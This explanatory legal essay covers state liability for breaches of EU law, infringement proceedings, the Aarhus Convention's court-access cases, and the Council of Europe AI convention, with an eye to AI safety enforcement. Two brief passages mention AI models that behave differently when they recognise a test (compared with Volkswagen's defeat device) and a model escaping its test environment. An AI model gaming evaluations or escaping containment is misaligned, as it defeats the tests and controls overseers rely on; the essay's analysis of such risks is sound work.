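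The regulation replaces some of the national procedural autonomy that the Court had accepted since *Rewe* with common rules for every cross-border case, so litigants do not have to challenge the national rules it replaces one by one. But common deadlines will not make a lenient authority propose higher fines. Each state also still funds its own authority, and an authority with too few investigators may meet a 15-month deadline by investigating less.

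## State liability and infringement proceedings

A member state breaks EU law if it never passes the statute a directive requires or leaves its regulator unable to do its job. The people it harms may be able to sue it for damages in its own courts under the doctrine of state liability, which the Court of Justice created through its case law in 1991. The European Commission can also use its powers under the treaties to bring infringement proceedings, which may end in fines.

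### Unpaid wages in Vicenza

Andrea Francovich worked for an electronics firm in Vicenza in 1983 and 1984 and received only occasional partial payments of his wages. A judge ordered the firm to pay him about 6 million lire, but the bailiff found the premises closed every time he visited. A second company, which had gone bankrupt, owed Danila Bonifaci and 33 colleagues more than 253 million lire. The wage guarantee directive from *Palmisani* was meant to protect such workers, but Italy had still not implemented it when the Court declared the country in breach in 1989.

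The Court of Justice held in *Andrea Francovich and Others v Italian Republic* (1991) that the workers could not rely on the directive directly. The directive was clear about who should receive money and the minimum amount, but it left Italy to decide which institution would pay and who would finance it. Because Italy had not decided, the workers had no institution to claim from.

The Court held that Italy had to compensate them for this failure. It reasoned that EU rules lose their full effect if people have no redress against a state that breaks them, especially where a right depends on the state acting first. It also relied on the states' treaty duty to take all appropriate measures to fulfil their obligations. National law governs how people bring such claims, subject to the principles of equivalence and effectiveness.

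Italy responded with the compensation decree at issue in *Palmisani*. Francovich himself seems to have gained nothing, because the Court held in 1995 that the directive covered only workers whose employers could go through collective insolvency proceedings, and his employer could not.

### When a breach is serious enough

Brasserie du Pêcheur, a brewery in Alsace, stopped exporting beer to Germany in 1981 because its beer did not meet the German purity law. The Court ruled against that law in 1987, and the brewery sued Germany for 1.8 million marks, a fraction of its loss. Meanwhile, the fishing companies from *Factortame* were claiming compensation for the months in 1989 when Britain had kept their boats off its register.

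The Court of Justice's *Brasserie du Pêcheur SA v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1996) decided both cases. Germany argued that *Francovich* only filled a gap for people who could not rely on an EU rule directly, and that only legislation could create a general right to damages. The Court rejected both arguments. A state is liable whichever branch of government breaks the rule, including its parliament. But the Court did not want the threat of damages to paralyse legislatures, so it borrowed the fairly strict conditions it already applied to the EU's own institutions:

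1. The rule must be intended to give rights to individuals.
2. The breach must be sufficiently serious.
3. The breach must have directly caused the claimant's loss.

A breach is sufficiently serious if the state "manifestly and gravely disregarded" the limits on its discretion. The national judge can consider how clear the rule was, how much discretion it left, whether the breach was deliberate, whether the mistake was excusable and whether an EU institution contributed to it. A breach is always sufficiently serious if it continues after a judgment or settled case law has made it clear. National law cannot require proof of any further fault or exclude damages for lost profits altogether.

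The less discretion a state has, the easier it is to establish a serious breach. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), Germany had missed the deadline for implementing a directive that protected package holidaymakers against their tour operator's bankruptcy, and the Court treated the delay as a serious breach in itself. In *British Telecommunications* (1996), Britain had misread a directive on public contracts. The Asser Institute quotes the Court's reasons for excusing the error: Britain had acted in good faith, other member states shared its reading, no case law had ruled that reading out, and the Commission had not warned against it.

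The same analysis treated the beer law's two bans differently. Germany's ban on selling foreign beers under the name "Bier" was hard to excuse, because *Cassis de Dijon* and later rulings had made it obvious that such a ban was unlawful. Its ban on additives was less clearly unlawful until 1987. The German Federal Court of Justice later rejected the brewery's claim because the additives ban, which was excusable, had kept its beer out. In the fishing companies' case, the House of Lords found in 1999 that Britain's breach was sufficiently serious, and the government settled for about £55 million.

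Excusing honest mistakes is reasonable, but it means a vague rule protects the state in two ways. People cannot rely on the rule directly, and a government that misapplies it can plausibly say its meaning was unclear.

### Errors by supreme courts

Gerhard Köbler, a law professor in Innsbruck, wanted a pay increment that Austria gave to professors with 15 years' service at Austrian universities. He reached 15 years only if his time at universities in other member states counted. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice about this, withdrew the question after the Court decided a similar German case, and then ruled against him. Köbler sued Austria for damages.

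In *Köbler* (2003), several governments objected that holding states liable for court rulings would undermine final judgments and the independence of judges. The Court answered that the original judgment stands and that the state, not the judge, pays the damages. It accepted that states can be liable for rulings by their courts of last resort, but only in the exceptional case where the court manifestly breaks EU law. The Court found that the Austrian judges had misread its case law and should not have withdrawn their question to it, but Köbler lost because the Court did not consider the error manifest.

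That is a demanding standard, and a claimant also has to persuade a lower court that the country's highest judges made an obvious mistake. *Why is the Köbler Principle Not Applied in Practice?* found reports of only about 35 such actions, four of them successful, in 13 years across 28 member states.

### Spain's extra conditions

After *Transportes Urbanos*, in which the Court struck down an extra hurdle for damages claims based on EU law, Spain wrote new rules. Its 2015 legislation allowed damages for a statute that breached EU law only on three conditions:

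- The Court of Justice had already declared the statute incompatible with EU law.
- The claimant had challenged the administrative decision that caused the loss, relying on EU law, and had lost by a final judgment.
- The claimant sued within a year of the publication of the Court's ruling, and then only for losses from the five years before it.

Spanish law allowed damages for harm caused by a statute that breached EU law only if the Court of Justice had already found the breach and the claimant had unsuccessfully challenged the administrative decision that caused the harm. Someone harmed by a statute that no official had yet applied could not meet the second condition, because there was no decision to challenge. The first condition was hard to defend after *Brasserie*, in which the Court had said that a person's right to damages cannot depend on whether the Commission chooses to sue. In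 *Commission v Spain* (2022), the Court held that the Spanish conditions breached the principle of effectiveness.

The Commission also argued that Spain violated the principle of equivalence by requiring a serious breach for claims based on EU law but not for claims based on its own constitution. The Court rejected this argument. It held that equivalence governs how people pursue a claim once EU law gives them one, and does not oblige a state to relax the EU conditions for liability, although a state may do so.

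### Rules that protect everyone

A claim can fail, however obvious the breach, if the rule does not give rights to individuals. In *JP* (2022), a resident of the Paris area sought €21 million from France for illness he blamed on air pollution. The Court had found in 2019 that France had persistently exceeded EU limits there. Advocate General Juliane Kokott thought the limits did give rights to the people who breathed the air, and that the need to prove causation would limit such claims. The Court disagreed because the directives protected public health and the environment in general. Residents could go to court to make the authorities draw up a proper air-quality plan, but EU law did not entitle them to damages.

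Oddly, the Court treats residents' health as a good enough reason to let them enforce the limits, but not to compensate them when the state ignores those limits for years. This distinction has the practical advantage of sparing states claims from millions of people.

The Court had taken a similar view of financial supervision in *Paul* (2004), a case brought by depositors at a failed German bank. Lock (2012), in *Is Private Enforcement of EU Law Through State Liability a Myth?*, explains that EU banking directives gave the depositors no right to proper supervision of the bank. However, a German court accepted that a separate directive gave them a right to deposit insurance, because that directive explicitly provided for payments to individuals. A duty to supervise AI developers would probably give the public no right to damages either, unless the text specified who could claim.

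Legislation can add such a right. A 2024 air quality directive entitles people to compensation if the authorities damage their health by intentionally or negligently breaking certain of its rules. Member states have until 11 December 2026 to write it into national law.

### How a state comes to pay a daily fine

Infringement proceedings don't depend on anyone proving a loss. They normally go through these stages:

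1. The Commission learns of a possible breach from a complaint or its own checks. It may first try to settle the matter informally in a "pre-infringement dialogue".
2. It sends the government a letter of formal notice. The government usually has two months to reply.
3. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission may issue a reasoned opinion, which sets out the breach and a deadline for ending it.
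4. If the state misses that deadline, the Commission may refer the case to the Court of Justice.
5. The Court decides whether the state is in breach. If so, the state must comply, but it usually pays nothing yet.
6. If the state still does not comply, the Commission sends another formal notice and may then return to the Court to ask for a financial penalty.
7. The Court can impose a lump sum for the time already lost, a penalty for each further day of breach, or both.

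A rubbish dump in Crete led to the first such penalty. In 1987 the Commission received a complaint that municipalities near Chania were dumping waste, some of it from hospitals and military bases, into the ravine of the river Kouroupitos. The Court found Greece in breach of two waste directives in 1992. Greece said local people opposed every new site, and the dumping continued. The Commission sent another formal notice in 1995 and a reasoned opinion, which is no longer required after a judgment, in 1996. It returned to the Court in 1997.

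In *Commission v Greece* (2000), a case about a waste dump and separate from the one about maize, the Court refused to accept local opposition as an excuse. The Commission had proposed a penalty of €24,600 a day, which it calculated by multiplying a basic rate of €500 a day by 6 for seriousness (out of 20), 2 for duration (out of 3) and 4.1 for Greece's ability to pay and voting weight in the Council. The Court, which is not bound by the Commission's figures, set the penalty at €20,000 a day, partly because the Commission had not fully proved the charge about toxic waste. Greece closed the dump in 2001, after paying about €5 million.

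The penalty against Greece seems to have worked within a year, but it came almost 13 years after the complaint, and Greece paid nothing for the years before it. A penalty of €20,000 a day is only €7.3 million a year, so a government could save money by waiting if compliance cost more than that. The Court has since ordered much larger payments. In 2005 it made France pay both a lump sum and a recurring penalty for failing to stop sales of undersized fish. Since 2009 it has also been able to impose a penalty in the first case against a state that has not notified the Commission of its measures to carry out a directive.

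Some governments still refuse to comply. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for disregarding a ruling on asylum. Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission deducted the money from its EU funds. A treaty body that pays its members nothing could not collect fines this way.

### Counting claims

Lock counted the state-liability cases that English and German courts decided in the 20 years after *Francovich*, plus a few in which a court had referred a question to the EU Court of Justice and he could not find a later judgment. He compared them with the Commission's cases against the same two countries.

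| | State-liability claims, 1992–2011 | Successful claims | Commission cases at the Court, 1992–2010 | Commission success rate, 2002–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (Commission cases: whole UK) | 25 | 9 (36%) | 97 | 78% |
| Germany | 37 | 8 (22%) | 200 | 88% |

In each country, more than 60 percent of the unsuccessful claims failed because the court found no sufficiently serious breach. Lock concluded that people overestimate state liability as a means of enforcing EU law, and that it is better seen as a way to compensate victims of grave breaches. About half the claimants had no commercial interest, which counts against an early fear that companies would benefit most.

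The low number of cases supports Lock's conclusion more than the low success rate does, because a government that expects to lose has good reason to settle, which leaves the doubtful claims for the judges. After *Dillenkofer*, Germany paid about 7,800 people a total of some €10 million, but the count treats this as one case. Lock thought settlements were unlikely to outnumber judgments, because governments usually win and so have reason to fight, but he had no figures for settlements. A count of lawsuits also cannot show how often a ministry implemented a directive on time because its lawyers feared a claim.

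The Commission's higher success rate is not a fair comparison either, because the Commission does not have to prove loss or a serious breach and can drop weak cases before they reach the Court. Most of its proceedings in the period Lock studied were against states that had failed to report any national law implementing a directive, which is easy to prove.

### The Commission's caseload

The Commission opened 874 infringement procedures between August 2025 and July 2026 and closed 499, with close to 2,000 pending (The Brussels Times, *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued*, 2026). New cases were up sharply from 567 in 2024 (European Parliament, *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025*, 2026) and 552 in calendar year 2025 (Bonini, *In 2025, the EU launched 552 infringement procedures and referred 71 cases*, 2026).

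A single directive can produce a case against every state that misses its deadline, so the rise in cases does not necessarily mean that states are breaking more rules. In September 2026, the Commission sent letters to 18 countries over one set of electricity market rules (The Brussels Times, *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms*, 2026).

Few infringement cases reach a judge. According to DevelopmentAid's *Commission enforcement of EU law in 2023 brings benefits to people*, 95 percent of the cases the Commission closed in 2023 ended at an early stage, and the Commission decided to refer 82 cases to the Court that year. Lock thought early closure usually meant that the state had fixed the problem, since a missing statute is easy to pass. That seems likely, but a new statute doesn't show that anyone enforces it.

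Infringement proceedings are also slow. The European Court of Auditors' *Enforcing EU law* (2024) found that the Commission had improved its management of cases but still took too long to close them. The Sofia Globe's *Infringement procedures* reports that average handling times can exceed two years, apparently for the informal stage alone, and that a growing share of formal cases take too long. Some states have failed to correct breaches despite several years of penalties.

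The figures also depend on which breaches the Commission pursues. The Court has held since 1989 that nobody can compel the Commission to sue a member state. Other states can sue but hardly ever do, and Lock listed only four such cases in the EU's history up to 2012. The Commission opened almost 3,000 cases in 2004, just over 1,200 in 2010 and about 530 in 2023. Daniel Kelemen and Tommaso Pavone argued in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?* (2023) that the Commission's leaders had held back from enforcement to keep governments' support for their legislative proposals. The Commission has described the change since 2017 as a matter of priorities, with more attention to the most serious breaches. On either explanation, the drop is poor evidence that compliance improved.

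The European Commission's *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* bases the choice of single-market priorities partly on how enforceable the issue is and how much businesses would benefit. A clear trade barrier fits those criteria better than an under-resourced safety regulator. In April 2026 the European Parliament complained that the Commission was reluctant to litigate even over clear and persistent breaches, often failed to follow up the Court's rulings, and did not explain its priorities well enough. It also regretted that the Commission had published no annual monitoring report for 2024, the first gap since 1983. On 3 December the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints* (2026) announced an investigation into how the Commission deals with complaints from the public.

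Delay in writing directives into national law is a measure of compliance that depends less on who decides to sue. The European Parliament cites an average delay of 11.9 months for single-market directives, even though state liability has existed for more than 30 years and since 2009 fines have been available in the first case.

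## The Aarhus Convention: a treaty enforced through national courts

The Paris resident who sued France over polluted air got no damages because the pollution limits protected the public in general. Rules like these need someone to enforce them on the public's behalf. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that European governments signed in Denmark in June 1998, gives part of that job to ordinary people and environmental associations. More than 40 states and the EU have joined it.

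The convention gives the public rights to obtain environmental information, to take part in decisions such as permits for industrial plants, and to go to court. It leaves the court cases to national judges and procedure. That makes it the closest precedent for an AI safety treaty that outsiders could enforce, especially since the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has applied its doctrine on national procedure to the convention.

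### "Criteria, if any"

Under Article 9 of the convention, people can seek review when an authority refuses their request for information. They can also challenge a permit for a major project if it affects them, and the convention treats environmental associations as affected.

Article 9(3) is broader, covering any act or omission by an authority or a private person that breaches national environmental law. It is also weaker, because it opens the courts only to members of the public who "meet the criteria, if any, laid down in its national law". The convention doesn't specify how strict these criteria may be, so a state could comply with the text while excluding almost everyone.

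Some states already had strict criteria for who could sue. Under a German doctrine, claimants generally have to rely on a rule that exists to protect them as individuals, so they cannot sue to protect wild animals such as bears. According to *Turning 'public interest litigation' into a positive obligation*, Austria, Croatia, Poland and Slovakia have the same doctrine or something close to it.

The EU could have narrowed the states' discretion through legislation. The Commission proposed a directive on access to environmental justice in 2003, but the member states did not support it. When the EU joined the convention in 2005, it declared that the states remained responsible for carrying out Article 9(3) in their own courts until the EU adopted its own rules.

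### Bears and artificial snow

The CJEU case *Lesoochranárske zoskupenie VLK v Ministerstvo životného prostredia Slovenskej republiky* (2011), known as *Slovak Brown Bear*, began when hunting associations and others applied for exemptions from wildlife protection rules. VLK, a Slovak conservation group, asked the environment ministry to make it a party to the proceedings. The ministry refused, and Slovak law generally allowed only parties to challenge the outcome in court.

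The Court held that it could interpret Article 9(3) despite the EU's declaration, because an EU directive protected the bear. VLK lost on direct effect, because a right that depends on national criteria is not precise enough for a judge to apply directly. But the Court relied on the principles of equivalence and effectiveness to hold that Slovak judges had to interpret their procedural rules, as far as possible, so that VLK could sue.

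That gave VLK most of what direct effect would have given it. The reasoning is a little strained, because the Court relied on rights that individuals derive from the directive without explaining what right a directive that protects bears gives a person. The duty to interpret also goes only as far as national law allows, as in *von Colson*.

A favourable ruling can also come too late. The Irish legal rights group FLAC describes a later case in which the same association opposed a fence around an extended deer reserve. The Slovak authorities approved the fence while the association was still arguing in court about its own status. In 2016 the Court held that they could not approve it while that dispute was pending.

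The CJEU went further in *Protect Natur-, Arten- und Landschaftsschutz Umweltorganisation v Bezirkshauptmannschaft Gmünd* (2017). An Austrian ski resort wanted to extend its permit for a snow-making plant that drew on a local river. Protect, an environmental association, objected that the noise was driving away protected birds. The district authority refused to treat Protect as a party because the association had no rights of its own under Austrian water law.

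The regional court dismissed Protect's case on a different ground, saying that Protect had lost its status as a party by failing to raise water-law objections by the end of the hearing. But under Austrian law only parties could raise such objections, and the authority had refused to make Protect a party. The Court of Justice observed that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible.

The Court of Justice rejected criteria so strict that associations could never sue. It did not object to the deadline in principle, since early objections can settle a dispute before it reaches a judge. Austria was regulating how people enforce an EU water directive, so the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter applied, and Article 47 does have direct effect. If Austrian judges could not interpret their law to let Protect sue, they had to set aside both the party requirement and the deadline.

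### Volkswagen's temperature window

Volkswagen sold diesel Golfs with software that recognised the official emissions test. On the road, the software cut back the exhaust-gas recirculation that limits nitrogen oxides, and the cars exceeded the legal limit. In October 2015 Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, ordered Volkswagen to remove the software. The company's update, which the KBA approved in June 2016, ran the recirculation at full strength only above 15°C, at 85 percent between −9°C and 11°C, and not at all below −9°C. Germany's average temperature in 2018 was 10.4°C, within the range where recirculation ran at 85 percent.

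The environmental association Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued to annul the approval. Germany had authorised it to bring environmental cases, but the statute only let such associations challenge the approval of a "project", such as a factory. A car is a "product", and products stayed outside the statute when parliament amended it in 2017, as expressly noted in the legislative record.

In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe eV v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2022), the CJEU held that the "criteria" in Article 9(3) concern who may sue, and that a state may not use them to exclude whole categories of environmental law from legal challenge. The German judges had wondered whether the large number of product approvals justified the restriction. The Court replied that a single approval can cover many vehicles. The KBA feared that anyone could sue, but Germany had already dealt with that risk by vetting its associations.

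The Court also interpreted the ban on such software strictly, holding that saving money is not a sufficient reason to use it. A manufacturer may use it only to avoid an immediate risk of engine damage that would endanger people in the car, and only if no other technical solution existed at the time of approval.

The administrative court that had referred the case then ruled against the approval (Schleswig-Holsteinisches Verwaltungsgericht, 2023). A higher court dismissed the appeals in September 2025, more than nine years after the KBA's decision. Volkswagen still planned to take the case to a German federal court, according to AFP's *Volkswagen to take Dieselgate case to U.S. federal court* (2025), whose headline misidentifies the court as American.

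### Approving a car and approving an AI model

If a national authority approved a frontier AI model, its decision would have a lot in common with the KBA's. It would certify one product that millions of people might use. A mistake would endanger the public, but few individuals could show that the safety rule existed to protect them personally. The developer would be satisfied with an approval and the authority would defend it, so without associations there might be nobody to challenge it. The cheating also has a rough parallel, because researchers have found AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test, although a model may learn to do this in training rather than being designed to, as Volkswagen's software was.

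Deutsche Umwelthilfe nevertheless had an easier case than an AI safety group would have. EU law set a numerical limit for nitrogen oxides and explicitly banned defeat devices, so a judge could compare the software's settings with German weather records. A judge would find it much harder to apply a duty to keep risk "acceptable". Evidence would also be harder to get, because anyone can buy a Golf and measure its exhaust, but outsiders usually cannot test an unreleased AI model or see the developer's results.

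Nine years is a large part of a car's life, and a frontier model would be obsolete much sooner. A challenge that took that long would therefore achieve little without interim relief of the kind granted in *Factortame*.

An AI safety association would also need a different legal basis, because Article 9(3) covers law "relating to the environment" and a statute on dangerous AI capabilities would not normally qualify. In the EU, the association might argue from Article 47 alone, but the Court has never said that Article 47 gives associations a general right to sue in the public interest. Outside the EU, it would need a clause like Article 9(3) in another treaty.

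### The cost of losing

Article 9(4) of the convention requires court procedures to offer effective remedies, including injunctions where appropriate, and not to be "prohibitively expensive". The condition on expense caused the most trouble in Britain, where the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs.

Lilian Pallikaropoulos challenged a permit for a cement works in Rugby to burn shredded tyres. She lost in the House of Lords in 2008 and faced bills totalling £88,100 from the Environment Agency and the government. In *Edwards* (2013), the Court of Justice held that the costs must not exceed the claimant's means, and must not be objectively unreasonable even if the claimant could pay them. Judges may also consider what was at stake, how complex the case was, whether it had a reasonable chance of success and whether it was frivolous. Pallikaropoulos's decision to go ahead with her case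 did not prove that she could afford to lose it. The UK Supreme Court then limited her liability to £25,000.

In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2014), the Court found the British system itself in breach. Judges could cap a claimant's costs in advance, but they had so much discretion that claimants could not predict whether they would get a cap or how high it would be. Claimants who wanted an interim injunction might also have to promise to compensate the other side if they later lost the case.

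The first judgment's requirement that judges consider each claimant's means is in tension with the second's requirement of predictability. England and Wales had already introduced fixed caps in April 2013. According to EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes* (2026), the most a losing party generally pays is £5,000 for an individual claimant, £10,000 for any other claimant and £35,000 for a defendant. Judges can vary these amounts. A fixed cap is crude, because £5,000 is trivial for some people and ruinous for others, but it lets claimants know the risk before suing.

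Caps on the legal costs a winner can recover have the opposite effect, because a group that wins but recovers only part of its lawyers' fees may not be able to afford the next case. The Irish Times' *Environmental groups take challenge to legal costs caps in successful cases* (2026) reports that two Irish associations are challenging new caps of this kind as a breach of Irish and EU law.

### The Compliance Committee

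The convention also has its own Compliance Committee, which the parties set up in 2002 by Decision I/7 to review what states do. Its nine members serve as individuals and do not represent governments. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Andrusevych and Kern, 2016) reprints the decision with a commentary.

Governments can complain about one another but hardly ever do. Almost all the complaints, about 200 so far, come from the public. Any person or association may complain without having suffered harm, though the Committee takes account of whether they could have used national remedies first.

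The Committee can find that a state has breached the convention and recommend changes, but it cannot annul a permit, award compensation or impose a fine. Its findings go to the Meeting of the Parties, which gathers roughly every four years and decides whether to endorse them. The Meeting can also issue a caution or, in serious cases, suspend a state's special rights under the convention.

Germany shows that this can work, though slowly and alongside a court. It used to recognise only associations that let any supporter join as a member, which excluded foundations. The Meeting criticised Germany in 2021, and the CJEU's Volkswagen ruling followed a year later. The German parliament did not adopt the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetzes und weiterer umweltrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundestag, 2026) until 25 June 2026. A Bundestag committee cited criticism from both bodies as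 the background to the reform, which would allow foundations to qualify. The statute still lists the decisions that associations may challenge. Product approvals had escaped challenge because they were not on the list. The law firm CMS saw no legal objection to a list but told parliament that it should aim for a complete one.

The EU was a reluctant party when its own conduct was at issue. In 2017 the Committee found that the EU's courts gave the public too little opportunity to challenge EU acts. The EU asked the other parties to take note of this finding rather than endorse it, and they postponed the decision to 2021. By then the EU had widened its Aarhus Regulation, which lets associations ask an EU institution to review its own acts, and the parties endorsed the finding.

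In September 2026 the General Court, the EU's lower court, held that two campaign groups could not use the wider regulation to challenge climate targets set by the EU legislature. Eckes and Mähönen (2026), in *Who Can Demand Justification for the EU’s Climate Ambition?*, found that outcome unsurprising, since the Commission cannot rewrite legislation when it implements it. A 2015 judgment is harder to defend. The Court of Justice refused to test the original regulation against Article 9(3) on the ground that the article has no direct effect, although four years earlier it had used the same article to widen access to national courts.

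Belarus responded most drastically. In 2021 its authorities dissolved Ecohome, an anti-nuclear association that had complained to the Compliance Committee. The Meeting of the Parties decided to suspend Belarus's special rights under the convention, and Belarus withdrew in 2022.

### Inside and outside the EU

A single resident in the EU can still use the convention effectively. In September 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on a Belgian wind farm whose permit the Walloon authorities had extended by ten years without a public inquiry. The Brussels Times' *EU court scrutinises lack of public participation in Walloon wind-farm expansion* (2026) reports that the authorities had followed Belgian legislation, but the Court held that they should have considered the convention's participation rules. The benefits may extend beyond the cases that claimants win, as Savaresi finds in *Courts and Climate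 Litigation* that the prospect of judicial scrutiny encourages authorities in the EU to plan better, although barriers to access remain. Dabrowska, in *The Court of Justice confirms environmental NGOs can challenge all violations*, notes that several Central and Eastern European states still allowed lawsuits only over certain permits and planning decisions when the Volkswagen ruling came out.

Britain is a useful comparison because it remained a party to the convention after leaving the EU. Its judges can no longer refer new environmental cases of this kind to the EU Court of Justice, the Charter no longer applies, and the convention alone does not allow them to set a statute aside. ClientEarth's *Is UK democracy working in the face of the climate emergency?* (2026) notes that Britain kept much of its EU-era environmental law but changed the systems for overseeing and enforcing it.

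Campaigners can still bring environmental cases in England. English standing rules were generous long before *Protect*, and in *Finch* (2024) a campaigner persuaded the Supreme Court that the assessment of an oil project in Surrey must include emissions from burning the oil. But the protection is narrowing in borderline cases. In *Global Feedback* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused to apply the costs caps to a challenge to tariff cuts under a trade deal with Australia, because the legislation had no environmental purpose. The CJEU had taken a broader view in the Volkswagen case, where it treated a single-market regulation as environmental law.

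The British government plans to change the costs rules by the end of 2027. EconoTimes reports that a taskforce commissioned by the government proposed doubling the caps at each stage of a challenge and removing protection from claimants who misuse judicial review. The taskforce also suggested a cap of 70 percent of the money raised for crowdfunded cases. It argued that low caps encourage hopeless claims and delay construction, which is a legitimate concern. The government has not adopted these figures and says it will respect the convention. Law360's *Infrastructure Judicial Review Overhaul Risks Legal Delays* describes separate plans to shield important infrastructure projects by limiting when people can sue or by putting the projects to a vote in Parliament.

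If ministers set the new caps too high by ordinary regulation, a claimant could invoke the common-law right of access to justice, which led the Supreme Court to quash fees for employment tribunals in 2017. English judges could not quash caps set by an Act of Parliament. The claimant's main recourse under the convention would then be the Compliance Committee, which first found British costs too high in 2010.

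## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The first binding international treaty on AI requires less of states than the Aarhus Convention, which at least obliges them to give some outsiders access to the courts. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, negotiated the AI treaty between 2022 and 2024. Eleven non-member states took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Mexico.

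The Council of Europe (2024) opened its AI convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention aims to keep the "lifecycle" of AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), the convention creates no new human rights but requires each party to apply its existing human rights obligations to AI.

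### Two ratifications out of five

The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records a second ratification, by Bosnia and Herzegovina, on 28 October.

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Its 27 member states are not expected to ratify either, because the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) states that "only the Union should become a party". That leaves the other 19 members, of which 15 have signed, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Besides Bosnia,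 two more of the 19 must ratify, plus one other signatory of any kind. The convention then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so the earliest possible date is 1 March 2027.

*Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) carries a later update saying that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after Britain, France and Norway ratified it, but none of them had. France, Germany and Italy have not signed individually and take part only through the EU, although a Council of Europe leaflet counts "all G7 members" among the 21 signatories.

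### Each state decides how to treat companies

Under Article 3(1)(a), a party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a welfare system. Most of what a frontier AI developer does falls under Article 3(1)(b), which requires a party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose and to declare how it will do so. The party can apply the convention's main principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time.

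According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include new legislation and may be voluntary. A party therefore only has to file a declaration and take some genuine step, which might be no more than supporting an industry code. If the United States ratified the convention, it could plausibly offer the White House accord as such a step. The one firm limit is that a party may not use this freedom to cut back its existing human rights obligations.

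By late October 2026, only three signatories had filed declarations on private companies. Norway promised in one sentence to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU promised the same for companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU, and said it would do this through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" but did not name any.

Anyone can therefore check the EU's promise against a published statute, whereas Ukraine's declaration contains nothing to check. But Ukraine signed during a war and has not ratified, and the drafters expected states that chose this option to develop their approach over time. The EU's declaration also has a weakness, because if the EU narrowed the AI Act, the protection it provides under the convention would probably shrink too. Another party would struggle to prove a breach because the convention's principles are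 so general.

### Security, defence and research

Article 3(4) excludes national defence altogether. Article 3(2) lets a party exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", even if a private company carries them out. Those activities must still respect international law, and the explanatory report limits the exemption to the security use. The convention still covers ordinary businesses' use of a model that an intelligence agency also uses.

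The AI convention gives no court or committee the power to test a claim of national security. In *Johnston*, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice refused to let a minister's certificate end a case. Someone in a Council of Europe country could still complain to the European Court of Human Rights if the activity covered by the claim violated the European Convention on Human Rights, but people in the United States and Japan don't have that option.

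For frontier AI, the research exclusion in Article 3(3) may matter more. The convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer may train and test a model for months before releasing it, and during that time someone could steal the model or it could escape its test environment. Testing on live websites might bring the work under the convention, but testing on an isolated network probably would not.

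According to the explanatory report, the design and development of a system that reaches users should in principle comply with the convention too. This narrows the exclusion for models that developers release. The convention does not define "made available", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a model that a company uses only internally.

### Remedies that fit domestic law

Article 14(1) requires "accessible and effective remedies" for human rights violations that result from AI, but only if the party's international obligations already require the remedy and the remedy is "consistent with its domestic legal system".

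Because of the first condition, the paragraph adds little for members of the Council of Europe. The European Convention on Human Rights already gives their residents a right to an effective remedy before a national authority. The paragraph requires correspondingly less of a state with fewer human rights commitments.

The second condition reverses the priority set by EU law, under which the principle of effectiveness can make national procedure give way to a right. Under Article 14, a government can argue that the remedy must give way to the national legal system. The general rule that domestic law cannot excuse a breach of a treaty does not fully answer this argument, because if a treaty requires only what domestic law allows, failing to provide more is not a breach. The explanatory report states that references to domestic law do not exempt states from their international obligations. This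 preserves a state's obligations under other treaties but does not add to them.

Article 14(2) is more concrete. Each party must take measures to ensure that:

- someone documents AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, and authorised bodies can see the records
- the people affected have enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced
- they have an effective way to complain to a competent authority

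If officials refused someone a benefit because of a software score, that person would need enough information to argue against the refusal. But the authority that hears the complaint does not have to be a court, and parties must make the records available to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable".

Article 15 requires effective procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects human rights, again in accordance with applicable international and domestic law. It also requires parties to "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Neither article mentions time limits, standing, legal costs or the burden of proof, which most of the EU cases were about. The convention also does not require penalties for companies that break the national rules.

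### Risk management and frontier models

Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation and apply repeatedly over a system's life. They must also require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". The article does not specify who should do the testing or what result should stop a release.

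Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that considers a ban and rejects it has met this requirement. A state could probably satisfy all of Article 16 with a documented risk procedure, as long as it could defend the procedure as proportionate to the danger.

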